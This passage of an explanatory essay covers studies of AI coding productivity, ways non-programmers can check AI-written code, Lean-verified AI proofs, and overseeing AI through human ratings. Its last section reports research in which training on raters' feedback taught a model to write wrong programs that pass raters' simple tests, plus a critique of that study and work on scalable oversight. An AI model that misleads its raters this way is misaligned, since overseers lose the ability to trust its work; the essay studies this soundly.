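| Agents that work alongside the developer | 217% | 62% |
| Agents that work alone until they finish | 105% | 7% |

The least active developers had the largest percentage gains from every tool, but with agents, the most active developers gained more commits. Before adopting agents, the least active averaged 0.4 commits a week, so their 217% increase was less than one extra commit a week. The most active averaged 20.7, so their 62% increase was about 13 extra.

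Activity is also a poor measure of skill. An excellent programmer whose employer keeps its code private may hardly appear on GitHub, while a beginner may save changes there, called commits, every few minutes. People may also adopt new tools when they are about to start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with Docker, a tool for packaging software that involves no AI, and found that its adopters' commits settled about 23% higher. This is too small to explain most of the average 109% increase with agents that work alongside the developer.

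The gains were also smaller for finished software than for written code. With these agents, developers changed 741% more lines of code and created 65% more pull requests, but published only 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. If a junior writes code much faster and a senior colleague has to review it, the junior's figures show the gain, but the time spent reviewing counts against the senior.

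In four app marketplaces, more new apps were appearing, but total use of new apps had not increased. The apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Either way, counts of code overstate what AI has added for software users.

Some of the gain in speed may also be temporary. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) found that projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, sped up at first, but their code became more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checkers. These problems lasted and later slowed the projects down. By contrast, *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with about 150 developers, found that AI made them faster without making their code harder to maintain. Staron's short post on that experiment, *Ai improves productivity in the short term, without decreasing maintainability*, concludes that agents will make good programmers fantastic and leave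 bad ones without a chance, because it helps to know what you want.

### What agents ask of their users

Staron's prediction is too strong, but there is reason to expect that agents, unlike code completion, favour skilled programmers. With code completion, the programmer has already decided what to build and where to put it. The tool supplies syntax and function names, which an expert knows by heart and a beginner would have to look up. With an agent, the programmer has to describe the whole job up front and then judge the finished change. A novice might ask for "a function that transfers money between two accounts". The backend programmer would add that the withdrawal and the deposit must succeed or fail together, and that a test should interrupt the transfer halfway.

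Suproteem Sarkar (2025), an economist at the University of Chicago, studied data from 1,000 organisations that used Cursor. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, less experienced developers accepted more of the tool's completions, but more experienced ones accepted more of its agent's code. An additional 6.6 years of experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to have the agent plan before writing code, and people who planned first accepted more of its code.

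Programmers can accept incorrect output, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better output. In the original worked example, the novice accepts more outputs than the expert, although both receive equally good work. If novices accept more completions, they may be getting more help or catching fewer errors. Missed errors are a weaker explanation for the agent result, in which experienced developers accepted more, because an expert who notices more errors should accept less. If the expert catches 80% of errors, the novice catches 20%, and neither rejects correct work, the expert accepts more only if she receives less than a quarter as many errors. Experienced developers therefore probably got better code from agents, perhaps because they asked for it more clearly, unless they chose easier tasks or checked less carefully.

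Designers, by contrast, accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers. They may have overlooked faults that an engineer would have noticed, as Premise 2 predicts, or they may have asked mostly for changes to the look of a page, which they can judge better than most engineers.

Sarkar also compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not. After the agent became the default, the first group merged 39% more code each week, and the share of changes they later reversed did not rise significantly. This is better evidence than acceptance alone, but the reversal rate does not include errors that nobody noticed. The results are also averages for whole organisations, so we cannot tell from them whether juniors or seniors produced the extra code.

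Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions suggests that the important skill is knowledge of the task, not of programming. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to follow. Anthropic's agent took about five actions per instruction for novices and twelve for experts. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. When a session ran into trouble, novices still met this standard in 4% of cases and experts in 15%.

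People who succeed more often with AI may still gain less from it. Suppose the accountant could have written none of those scripts alone, and a software engineer could have written 20% of hers to the same standard. He would gain 29 percentage points and she would gain 14, although she succeeds more often. Anthropic has no data on what its users could have done without an agent, so its figures are compatible with the view that people who cannot program gain most. The main exception would be people who know neither programming nor the subject, since an agent can do little with a request that its user cannot explain.

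### Experts on code they know well

METR did measure what programmers could do without AI. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both now long out of date.

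Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

These developers could recognise bad code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line it wrote. They also judged time reasonably well in general, since the tasks they expected to be long usually were, but they misjudged how AI changed the time a task took. To see that difference, they would have had to do the same task both with and without AI, which people rarely do at work. Some said that using AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster than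 it was.

Catching most errors in AI code therefore helps a user avoid accepting bad code, but it doesn't stop them from overestimating how much AI helps. The hidden errors explanation doesn't account for this overestimate, because an expert can make it even after judging every line correctly.

The trial also allows a rare comparison of the same people on more and less familiar work. For each task in the second half of the study, developers rated their experience with that type of task, from "never done this" to "I am an expert". AI slowed them down more on the types of task they knew best and on tasks they could do largely from memory. One developer, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

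This supports the explanation that the gains are real, but METR used data from 16 people to examine 21 possible influences on the result, so some patterns could have appeared by chance. The less familiar tasks were also in projects the developers had known for years. A newcomer to the same code might have gained much more, or might have accepted changes that these developers rejected.

The trial was better than most at keeping quality constant. The developers submitted their work to their projects, where another developer usually reviewed it, and the time they spent on corrections counted towards the total. The quality of the work seemed similar with and without AI, so as far as METR could tell, the developers' extra time with AI did not go into producing better work.

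### The same experiment with newer tools

METR (2026) repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and did not find a slowdown again. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new participants, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

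METR believes the true gains were probably larger than measured, because the experiment was losing the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

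Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 10 hours out of 40, or 25%. If the developer holds back from the experiment four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining six is 2 hours out of 24, or about 8%.

METR could not correct for this because it does not know how long the missing tasks would have taken. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some participants let an agent work on one task while they did another, which made it hard to tell how long either had taken.

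The new participants came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. After the first trial, METR thought AI might help more on such projects, but these developers seemed to save less time than the returning ones. The two groups' confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. METR did not compare familiar with unfamiliar tasks this time, so it remains uncertain whether experts still gain least on the work they know best.

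In early 2026, many programmers with around ten years' experience valued AI so much that they refused to give it up for half their tasks, even for $50 an hour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people think poorly of AI in their own field. They may have overestimated its benefits, as the first group did, but the experiment concerned their own projects, so they cannot have been judging AI by its work in fields they knew nothing about.

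### Whether experts bring harder tasks

Experts who ask more of AI than novices do could see it fail more often and still value it highly. Some of Anthropic's data point that way. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the estimated freelance price of the work was about twice as high for the most expert users as for the least expert. If price reflects difficulty, experts were getting stuck on harder problems than novices were.

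However, this applies only to the sessions that went wrong. Experts ran into trouble less often, so the sessions where they did would tend to be unusually hard, even if their work overall was no harder than anyone else's.

Open-source projects provide some evidence against the explanation. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written pull requests that developers had accepted. Core developers, who do most of the work on a project, mainly gave agents documentation and tests to write. Peripheral developers, who contribute less, gave them a wider range of tasks. Documentation is often easier than a new feature, so the people who knew the code best may have kept the harder work for themselves. If so, they would see AI fail less often in their own field.

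However, tests can be as hard to write as the code they check. The study also excluded rejected pull requests, so it would miss core developers' attempts to use agents on difficult features if they discarded the results. It found that peripheral developers tended to accept changes even when the checks on them were incomplete, which is a simpler cause of undetected errors than a lack of knowledge.

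Users as a whole do give AI harder work as it improves. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes Cursor and Sarkar's study of 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. Simple requests grew by 22% and complex ones by 68%. When better models appeared, developers first did more of the same kind of work, then started asking for harder things after four to six weeks.

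If programmers give AI harder tasks as it improves, their ratings of it could stay flat. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 90% accuracy on a programmer's usual tasks, and she then moves on to tasks where it is right 80% of the time. She will see it fail as often as before. Experts may move on sooner than novices because they have harder tasks waiting, but the figures are not broken down by experience. So there is little direct evidence that experts give AI harder tasks, and none of these studies measured task difficulty independently of who was asking.

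### When the person or the AI is better alone

Most experiments that count right answers are outside programming. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, as it did in the same researchers' larger 2026 analysis.

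According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone teaches, combinations of people and AI did best on tasks that people could do better than the AI. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, and people who made the final decision with its help did worse.

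Clark concludes that people who are poor at a task are also poor at supervising it. The novice in the worked example was also a poor supervisor once he sometimes rejected correct work, although AI still helped him far more than it helped the expert. So the person who gains more from AI can be the one who adds less to it. A less skilled programmer may be right to call AI a great help while making the result no more correct, or even less correct, than it would have been without their input.

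As AI improves, it will outperform more people, so more users should be in the novice's position. A programmer who wrote better database queries than AI in 2024, and improved the AI's queries by correcting them, may be worse than AI in 2026 and make some of its queries worse by changing them. But the experiments are an imperfect guide to this, because tasks that people do better than AI differ from other tasks in many ways, and those differences might explain why people and AI do well on them together. People working with AI also did better at creating something than at making decisions, and programmers do both.

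The outcome may also depend on how people and AI combine their answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. In such a group, a less accurate member can still improve the result by being right where the others are wrong. Someone with the final say over an AI's answer also has to know when to overrule it.

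## Ways to check code one could not have written

People can know when to overrule an AI on work they could not have done themselves if checking the work takes less skill than doing it. Drawing up a school timetable is hard, but anyone can check a finished one by looking for a teacher who has to be in two rooms at once. If the AI replies that no timetable is possible, the user has no such easy check, because a single example cannot prove that something is impossible.

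Someone who cannot program can sometimes prove that code is wrong, but rarely that it is right. If they see a program charge a customer twice, they know it has a fault, but it could charge 100 customers correctly and still have one. They therefore have to decide how far to trust the code's author.

### Judging an expert from outside

Novices face the same problem with human experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and discussed five kinds of evidence the novice might use. He called a statement *esoteric* if novices cannot judge whether it is true and *exoteric* if they can.

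A novice can judge experts partly by how they argue. Even without understanding their premises, the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman considered quick, smooth answers much weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can give them. From an AI, they are almost no evidence, because it explains faulty code as fluently as correct code.

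Novices can also count how many other experts agree, but Goldman showed that this count can mislead. If a guru's thousand followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence. A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Two copies of one AI model may fail this condition, because they tend to overlook the same things.

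Credentials are evidence that other experts have approved of someone. The nearest equivalent for AI is a benchmark score, but it is a less reliable guide to other work. A surgeon's qualification covers most of what surgeons do, while a model can pass very hard tests and still fail at something simple. The user also has to know which benchmark resembles their task.

Goldman's fourth kind of evidence is bias. He cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI has no financial interest of its own, but the company that sells it does, which is a reason to discount the company's own figures. Knowing this does not help a user find the faulty line in a program.

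Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Hardly anyone in 2000 could judge a prediction that there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it was right. Someone who could never repair an air conditioner can also tell when it works again. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things, when there were countless ways to be wrong, probably isn't guessing.

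A track record carries over to AI better than the other four, since a user can collect hundreds of results in a few weeks. But it covers only faults that eventually become visible. The novice in the original worked example missed most of the AI's errors, so any track record he compiled would be far too favorable. The company may also have replaced the model since the record was compiled.

### Buying what one cannot judge

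Economists have studied the same difficulty in markets. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea of a *credence good* in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A driver whose car starts again after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part, whereas buyers can inspect clothes before they pay and judge wine by drinking it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) name software as a prime example in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Some economists also use the term for goods whose quality stays hard to judge even after use, such as organic food. Much software fits this definition because of hidden security flaws.

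Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish between giving buyers less treatment than they need and giving them more. An AI can make both mistakes, by leaving out a safeguard or by writing 2,000 lines where 50 would do. Knowledge seems to protect buyers. In a Swiss study the paper cites, ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

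Drivers are sometimes told to ask the mechanic for the old part, which at least proves that the mechanic replaced it. Economists call this *verifiability*, meaning that buyers can see what they got. *Liability* means that the seller has to provide something good enough to solve the problem. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people play buyers and sellers under different rules. Liability made the market much more efficient, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers still often provided too little.

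AI users are usually in the weaker position. They can read every line of the code, but most have little recourse if it is inadequate. But liability would not solve the whole problem, because the theory is about sellers who know what the buyer needs and cheat. An AI's faults are often mistakes, and a company that wanted to prevent them would still have to find them.

Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, consider it crucial to the problem of fraud that the same supplier diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that doctors do not profit from the drugs they prescribe. The same remedy can be applied to code by having one party write it and another decide whether it is finished.

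### A script that charges club members

Suppose the treasurer of a swimming club, who cannot program, asks a coding agent for a script to collect fees by card. The club has 300 members. Adults pay £30 a month and children under 16 pay £15. New members pay only for the rest of the month, including the day they join. The agent's script has six faults.

| Fault | What is most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
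| It crashes if a birth date is missing | Running it |
| It charges some children the adult fee | Inspecting the output |
| It charges new members for one day too few | A case with a known answer |
| It charges a member again if the payment company's reply gets lost | An automated test that simulates the lost reply |
| It saves members' names and payments in a public folder of the club's website | Review by a second AI or an expert |
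| It charges people twice if the membership list includes them twice | Someone who knows that the list has duplicates |

Running the script takes no knowledge of programming, and it reveals the crash if a birth date is missing from the list. But the treasurer has to know not to run it on real accounts. Payment companies commonly offer a test mode with made-up cards, but she may not know to ask for it. A coding agent will probably have fixed the more obvious crashes already.

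She can then ask for a list of the charges the script would make and check it. Her knowledge of the club matters more here than programming skill, because she will see that £30 is wrong for a nine-year-old. She is less likely to question £14 for an adult who joined on 16 June, since the amount looks reasonable. She also can't learn anything about the public folder from the list.

To catch the wrong £14, she needs a case whose answer she has worked out herself. June has 30 days, and 15 of them remain on the 16th if she counts that day, so the fee should be £15. The script calculates it like this:

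```python
def first_fee(join_day, days_in_month):
    return 30 * (days_in_month - join_day) / days_in_month
```

The subtraction leaves out the day of joining. The treasurer can see that £14 is not £15 without understanding this, but she has to choose her cases well. If the fault affects 3 of the 300 members and she checks 20 at random, she has an 81% chance of missing all three. She would do better to check cases where a rule changes, such as a member who joins on the last day of the month. This script would charge that member nothing. She should also compare individual fees instead of the total, because an overcharge and an undercharge can cancel out when added together.

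A statistical script is harder to check against a known answer, since the user often needs the script to find that answer. One solution is to invent data with a known average or trend and see whether the script recovers it, though the user still has to understand what the statistic means.

### Automated tests

An automated test is a known-answer case that the computer repeats whenever the code changes. In Python, this one stops with an error if the fee is wrong:

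```python
assert first_fee(16, 30) == 15
```

Tests can also imitate events that the treasurer would struggle to produce by hand. Suppose the payment company takes a member's £30 but its reply gets lost. The script treats the payment as failed and tries again. A test can simulate the lost reply and count the charges. The usual remedy is to give each charge a unique reference, so the payment company can recognise the second attempt as a repeat.

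A backend programmer would probably think of this test, but the treasurer would not. She could ask the agent to write the tests, but it might work out the expected answers from its own faulty code. A test that expects £14 would then pass and make the wrong fee look correct. To catch this, she can ask for the test cases as a table of joining dates and fees, which she can check without reading code.

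Testing depends less on knowing how the code works than on knowing what could go wrong. O'Brien and colleagues found that even researchers who program seldom mention testing. Tests that check whether a program does what it should can also miss behavior it should not allow, as in Wu and colleagues' security benchmark.

### A second AI

A second AI can look for problems that the treasurer would never think of. How much its approval is worth depends on Goldman's condition. Suppose that the first AI's scripts are correct with probability *a*, and that the second approves a share *r* of the correct ones and a share *w* of the wrong ones. After an approval, the chance that a script is correct is

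ar / (ar + (1 − a)w)

If the first AI's scripts are correct 80% of the time and a second AI approves 90% of them whether or not they are correct, an approved script still has an 80% chance of being correct. If the second AI approves 90% of the correct scripts but only 30% of the wrong ones, that chance rises to 92%. Another company's model is more likely to tell correct scripts from wrong ones than a copy of the first AI, though both companies' models may have learned the same bad practices from the same public code.

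The treasurer can learn more by asking the second AI for an example that makes the script fail than by asking whether the script is correct. If the AI answers that a lost reply would cause a second charge, she can ask for a test that reproduces the problem and look for two payments in her test account. This lets her check a claim that otherwise only a programmer could judge, so she no longer needs to trust the AI about it. She could check its warning about the public folder just as easily, by opening the file in a browser without logging in.

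Some objections are harder to test. If the second AI lists ten problems and eight are false alarms, the treasurer may not know which two matter, and an unnecessary change could introduce a new fault. The second AI is also unlikely to point out duplicates in a membership list it has not seen.

### Expert review

A programmer who has built payment systems would look for the double charge straight away and ask where the script stores members' data. The treasurer would not have to know what to ask, which is the main advantage of an expert over an AI that raises such problems only when asked the right question.

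But she would have to choose the right expert. Mousavi and colleagues showed that general programming experience does not guarantee secure code, so she would be back to judging credentials and track records. The expert would also depend on her to explain the club's rules and could reasonably assume that each row of the list was a different person.

An hour of a specialist's time may cost more than the script saves. The treasurer could leave the specialist much less code to review by letting the payment company's subscription service collect the money and using the script only to calculate the amounts. She could check most of the rest herself.

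### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the reader

A mathematical proof can cover every situation a program might meet, while even the best tests cover only some. Lean is the leading tool for checking such proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians rewrite a proof as code that Lean can verify, which reduces the need for repeated checking by hand. In the same way, someone could prove that the treasurer's script never charges a member more than once a month, given assumptions about how the payment company's system behaves.

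The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how much a reader can then take on trust. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of on–off switches meets every condition on a long list, where each condition involves three switches. As with the timetable, a proposed setting is easy to check but hard to find, because *n* switches have 2^n possible settings. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest lists.

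On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any positive *c*. Both companies also published Lean proofs. Readers can accept the result without following the argument, because Lean has checked every step.

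Lean checks the theorem as written in the Lean file, which may differ from the one in the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Anthropic kept the file short so that people could compare the two.

In OpenAI's case the two did differ. Leaving out constant factors, these are the exponents:

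| | Exponent of 2 in the number of steps |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | n log log n / √(log n) |
| OpenAI's Lean proof | n (log log n)² / √(log n) |

Lean checked a weaker theorem than the one in the paper, because the exponent in the Lean proof is larger. The weaker theorem still refutes the hypothesis, because its exponent also grows more slowly than *n*. Szeider compared the formal statement with the intended result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found it correct for the weaker bound.

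Both Lean proofs also count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers give times for a model of an ordinary computer. According to Novaknown, in November, volunteer Carlos Toledo reported checks that closed this gap, although some connecting steps were still in prose. Toledo noted that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". Someone comparing the definitions has to know what 3-SAT is, how to count steps and what the hypothesis says, but not how the new method works.

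People can also misunderstand what a correct theorem means in practice. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 switches or conditions, far more than any computer could store. The method therefore won't improve scheduling software, though someone who heard that AI had found a faster way to solve 3-SAT might expect it to.

In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician describes reading another AI-made Lean file in May 2026. The company Logical Intelligence had used its system to formalise an AI-written counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The file proved that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of number theory, but it did not prove that theorem. Someone who checked only whether Lean had accepted the file would not have known that the result was conditional.

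Very occasionally, the checker is wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about a simple number sequence, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its core. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report, according to their account in skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Using two checkers is safer, since a separate one called nanoda did not have that bug. But one false proof can exploit different bugs in both, according to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026).

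For the treasurer, the wording of the theorem matters much more than bugs in Lean. If "member" in the proof means a row of the membership list, the theorem can be true even though the script charges some people twice. She can notice this without knowing how to program, but she needs to know that the list has duplicates and understand what "member" means in the proof.

### How vibe coders check

In practice, most people who vibe code rely on simpler checks. In the survey that Fawzy and colleagues published in May 2026, non-developers, novices and professionals rated statements about their habits from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the median answers:

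| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If an error occurs, I ask the AI again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

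Only the last two differed significantly between the groups. The answers to the second statement are hard to compare, because a non-developer might take careful testing to mean pressing every button, while a professional might take it to mean reading every line.

All three groups also tended to agree that the code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and non-developers were no less likely than professionals to think that it looked correct but hid deeper problems. Fawzy and colleagues describe a perception–action gap, in which people know the code may be faulty but differ in their ability to do anything about it. These answers suggest that people who cannot program are aware of the risk in general, though they could still be sure that their own app is fine.

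The odds of checking more often rose by about 15% (95% confidence interval 1% to 31%) with each step up the survey's scale of weekly hours spent programming without vibe coding. Nearly half of the non-developers never programmed without vibe coding.

Fawzy and colleagues inferred the gap from what people said about themselves and did not watch them work. The groups are also less distinct than they seem. The researchers asked 96 people about their experience twice, four weeks apart, and 25 put themselves in a different group the second time.

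### Who pays for unchecked code

If the treasurer's script charges people twice or publishes their names, the members suffer, although they did not choose to use AI and had no chance to check the code. With credence goods such as car repairs, the person harmed by bad work is usually the one who paid for it. About 31% of the non-developers in Fawzy and colleagues' survey had used vibe coding to make web or mobile apps, and 17% had used it for work that went into production.

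Some apps of this kind have exposed their users' data. In May 2025 the news site Semafor reported that an employee of Replit had scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable, a competing service that builds web apps from descriptions in ordinary language. In 170 of them, anyone could access users' information, such as names, email addresses and financial details, because the rules about who could read the database were missing or faulty. An app's maker would not notice this flaw by using the app normally and would have to try to read another user's data to find it.

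Having colleagues or maintainers review the code takes up their time. Hale (2026) says in *AI is helping coders save time* that AI's speed at writing code is bad for reviewers, because a person takes much longer to judge a change than an AI takes to write one. In January 2026 the makers of tldraw, a drawing tool with public code, announced that they would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. They had received many that were entirely AI-generated, and although some were formally correct, most showed a poor understanding of the project. A contributor who doesn't know the codebase cannot easily tell when a change is unsuitable, so the maintainers have to check.

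The same happens with reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so a false one that took a minute to generate could use up between an hour and a half and twelve hours of the project's time. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for security reports, partly to discourage people from sending ones they had not checked.

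In the autumn of 2025, curl's maintainers fixed dozens of real bugs from a list that Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, had compiled with AI tools.

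## Rating and overseeing AI that knows more than its overseer

Errors that people miss can also shape later AI models, because companies train models partly on people's ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The company then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This works well if people can judge an answer more easily than they could write one, but otherwise it rewards answers that only seem right.

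Suppose raters compare two Python functions that find the median of a list. The median is the middle number when the numbers are in order, or the average of the middle two if the list has an even length.

```python
# Program A
def median(v):
    v = sorted(v)
    n = len(v)
    return (v[(n - 1) // 2] + v[n // 2]) / 2

# Program B
def median(values):
    """Return the median, the middle value of a list of numbers."""
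    ordered = sorted(values)       # put the numbers in order
    middle = len(ordered) // 2     # find the middle position
    return ordered[middle]
```

Program A is correct, but it has no comments and its last line takes some effort to understand. Program B is easy to follow and gives the right answer for any list of odd length, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 10 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. A rater who tests both programs on a list of three numbers will get the same result from each and will probably prefer B.

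Training then passes the raters' mistake on to the model:

1. Suppose 20% of raters notice the error and choose A, while the other 80% choose B.
2. The reward model learns scores that reproduce these shares. In the usual formula, A's score minus B's is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4.
3. The company trains the original model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from what it wrote before. In theory, this multiplies the odds of its writing A instead of B by e^(−1.4/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

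If the model wrote A and B equally often before training, it will afterwards write B, the wrong program, 80% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 0.5. If 80% of raters had noticed the error, training would have favoured A just as strongly. So if fewer than half of the raters notice the error, training on their ratings makes the model more likely to make it.

If raters mark down crashes but overlook wrong medians, the model learns to avoid crashes but keeps returning wrong medians. The raters then catch a smaller share of its errors, as also happens when a coding agent fixes its own crashes.

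For code, companies can reward a model for passing automated tests instead of using ratings, though someone has to think of the tests. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that training still relies heavily on ratings by experts or by other AI models in areas such as creative writing and experiment design, where programs cannot easily check the result.

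### Student raters and wrong programs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with code. They used a small, now outdated DeepSeek model and hard programming problems with about 34 tests each. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated one. Because raters in a pilot study had usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the problem's two simplest tests.

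Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that raters accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Raters' verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |

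After the model's training, the raters' detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%. They approved its programs 14 percentage points more often, though the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The raters spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the change.

Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training, some passed all of the rater's three to five tests. The later programs were also more tangled, which made them harder to check by reading. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for full correctness, it misled people far less.

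Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), concentrating on a second task, in which the model answered questions about long stories. The training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model had not seen the stories at all. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could increase its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

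After they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was learning to exploit the reward model. Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate, because real raters also lack the time to check long documents.

The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training or the human ratings for this task, so nobody knows how much of the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% would remain in a better experiment. They do accept that training on feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems, though those learned from users' feedback rather than paid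 raters'. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a faulty program may therefore help train the next model to write similar ones.

All of Wen's raters were fairly skilled, and the study did not compare better raters with worse ones. Companies can hire better raters, but only as long as somebody is skilled enough to judge the work. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided.

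### Sandwiching

Such a method is hard to test, because nobody can tell whether the supervision succeeded unless someone can judge the AI's work. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a solution called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which the AI is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work from the AI without expert help, and experts then grade the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and doctors then check whether they succeeded. Similarly, the swimming club's treasurer could supervise a coding agent until she was satisfied with its payment script, and a payments specialist could then look for faults she had missed.

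*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version that needed no experts because it used multiple-choice questions with known answers. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult. Participants could question an AI model from 2022 in any way they liked.

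| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

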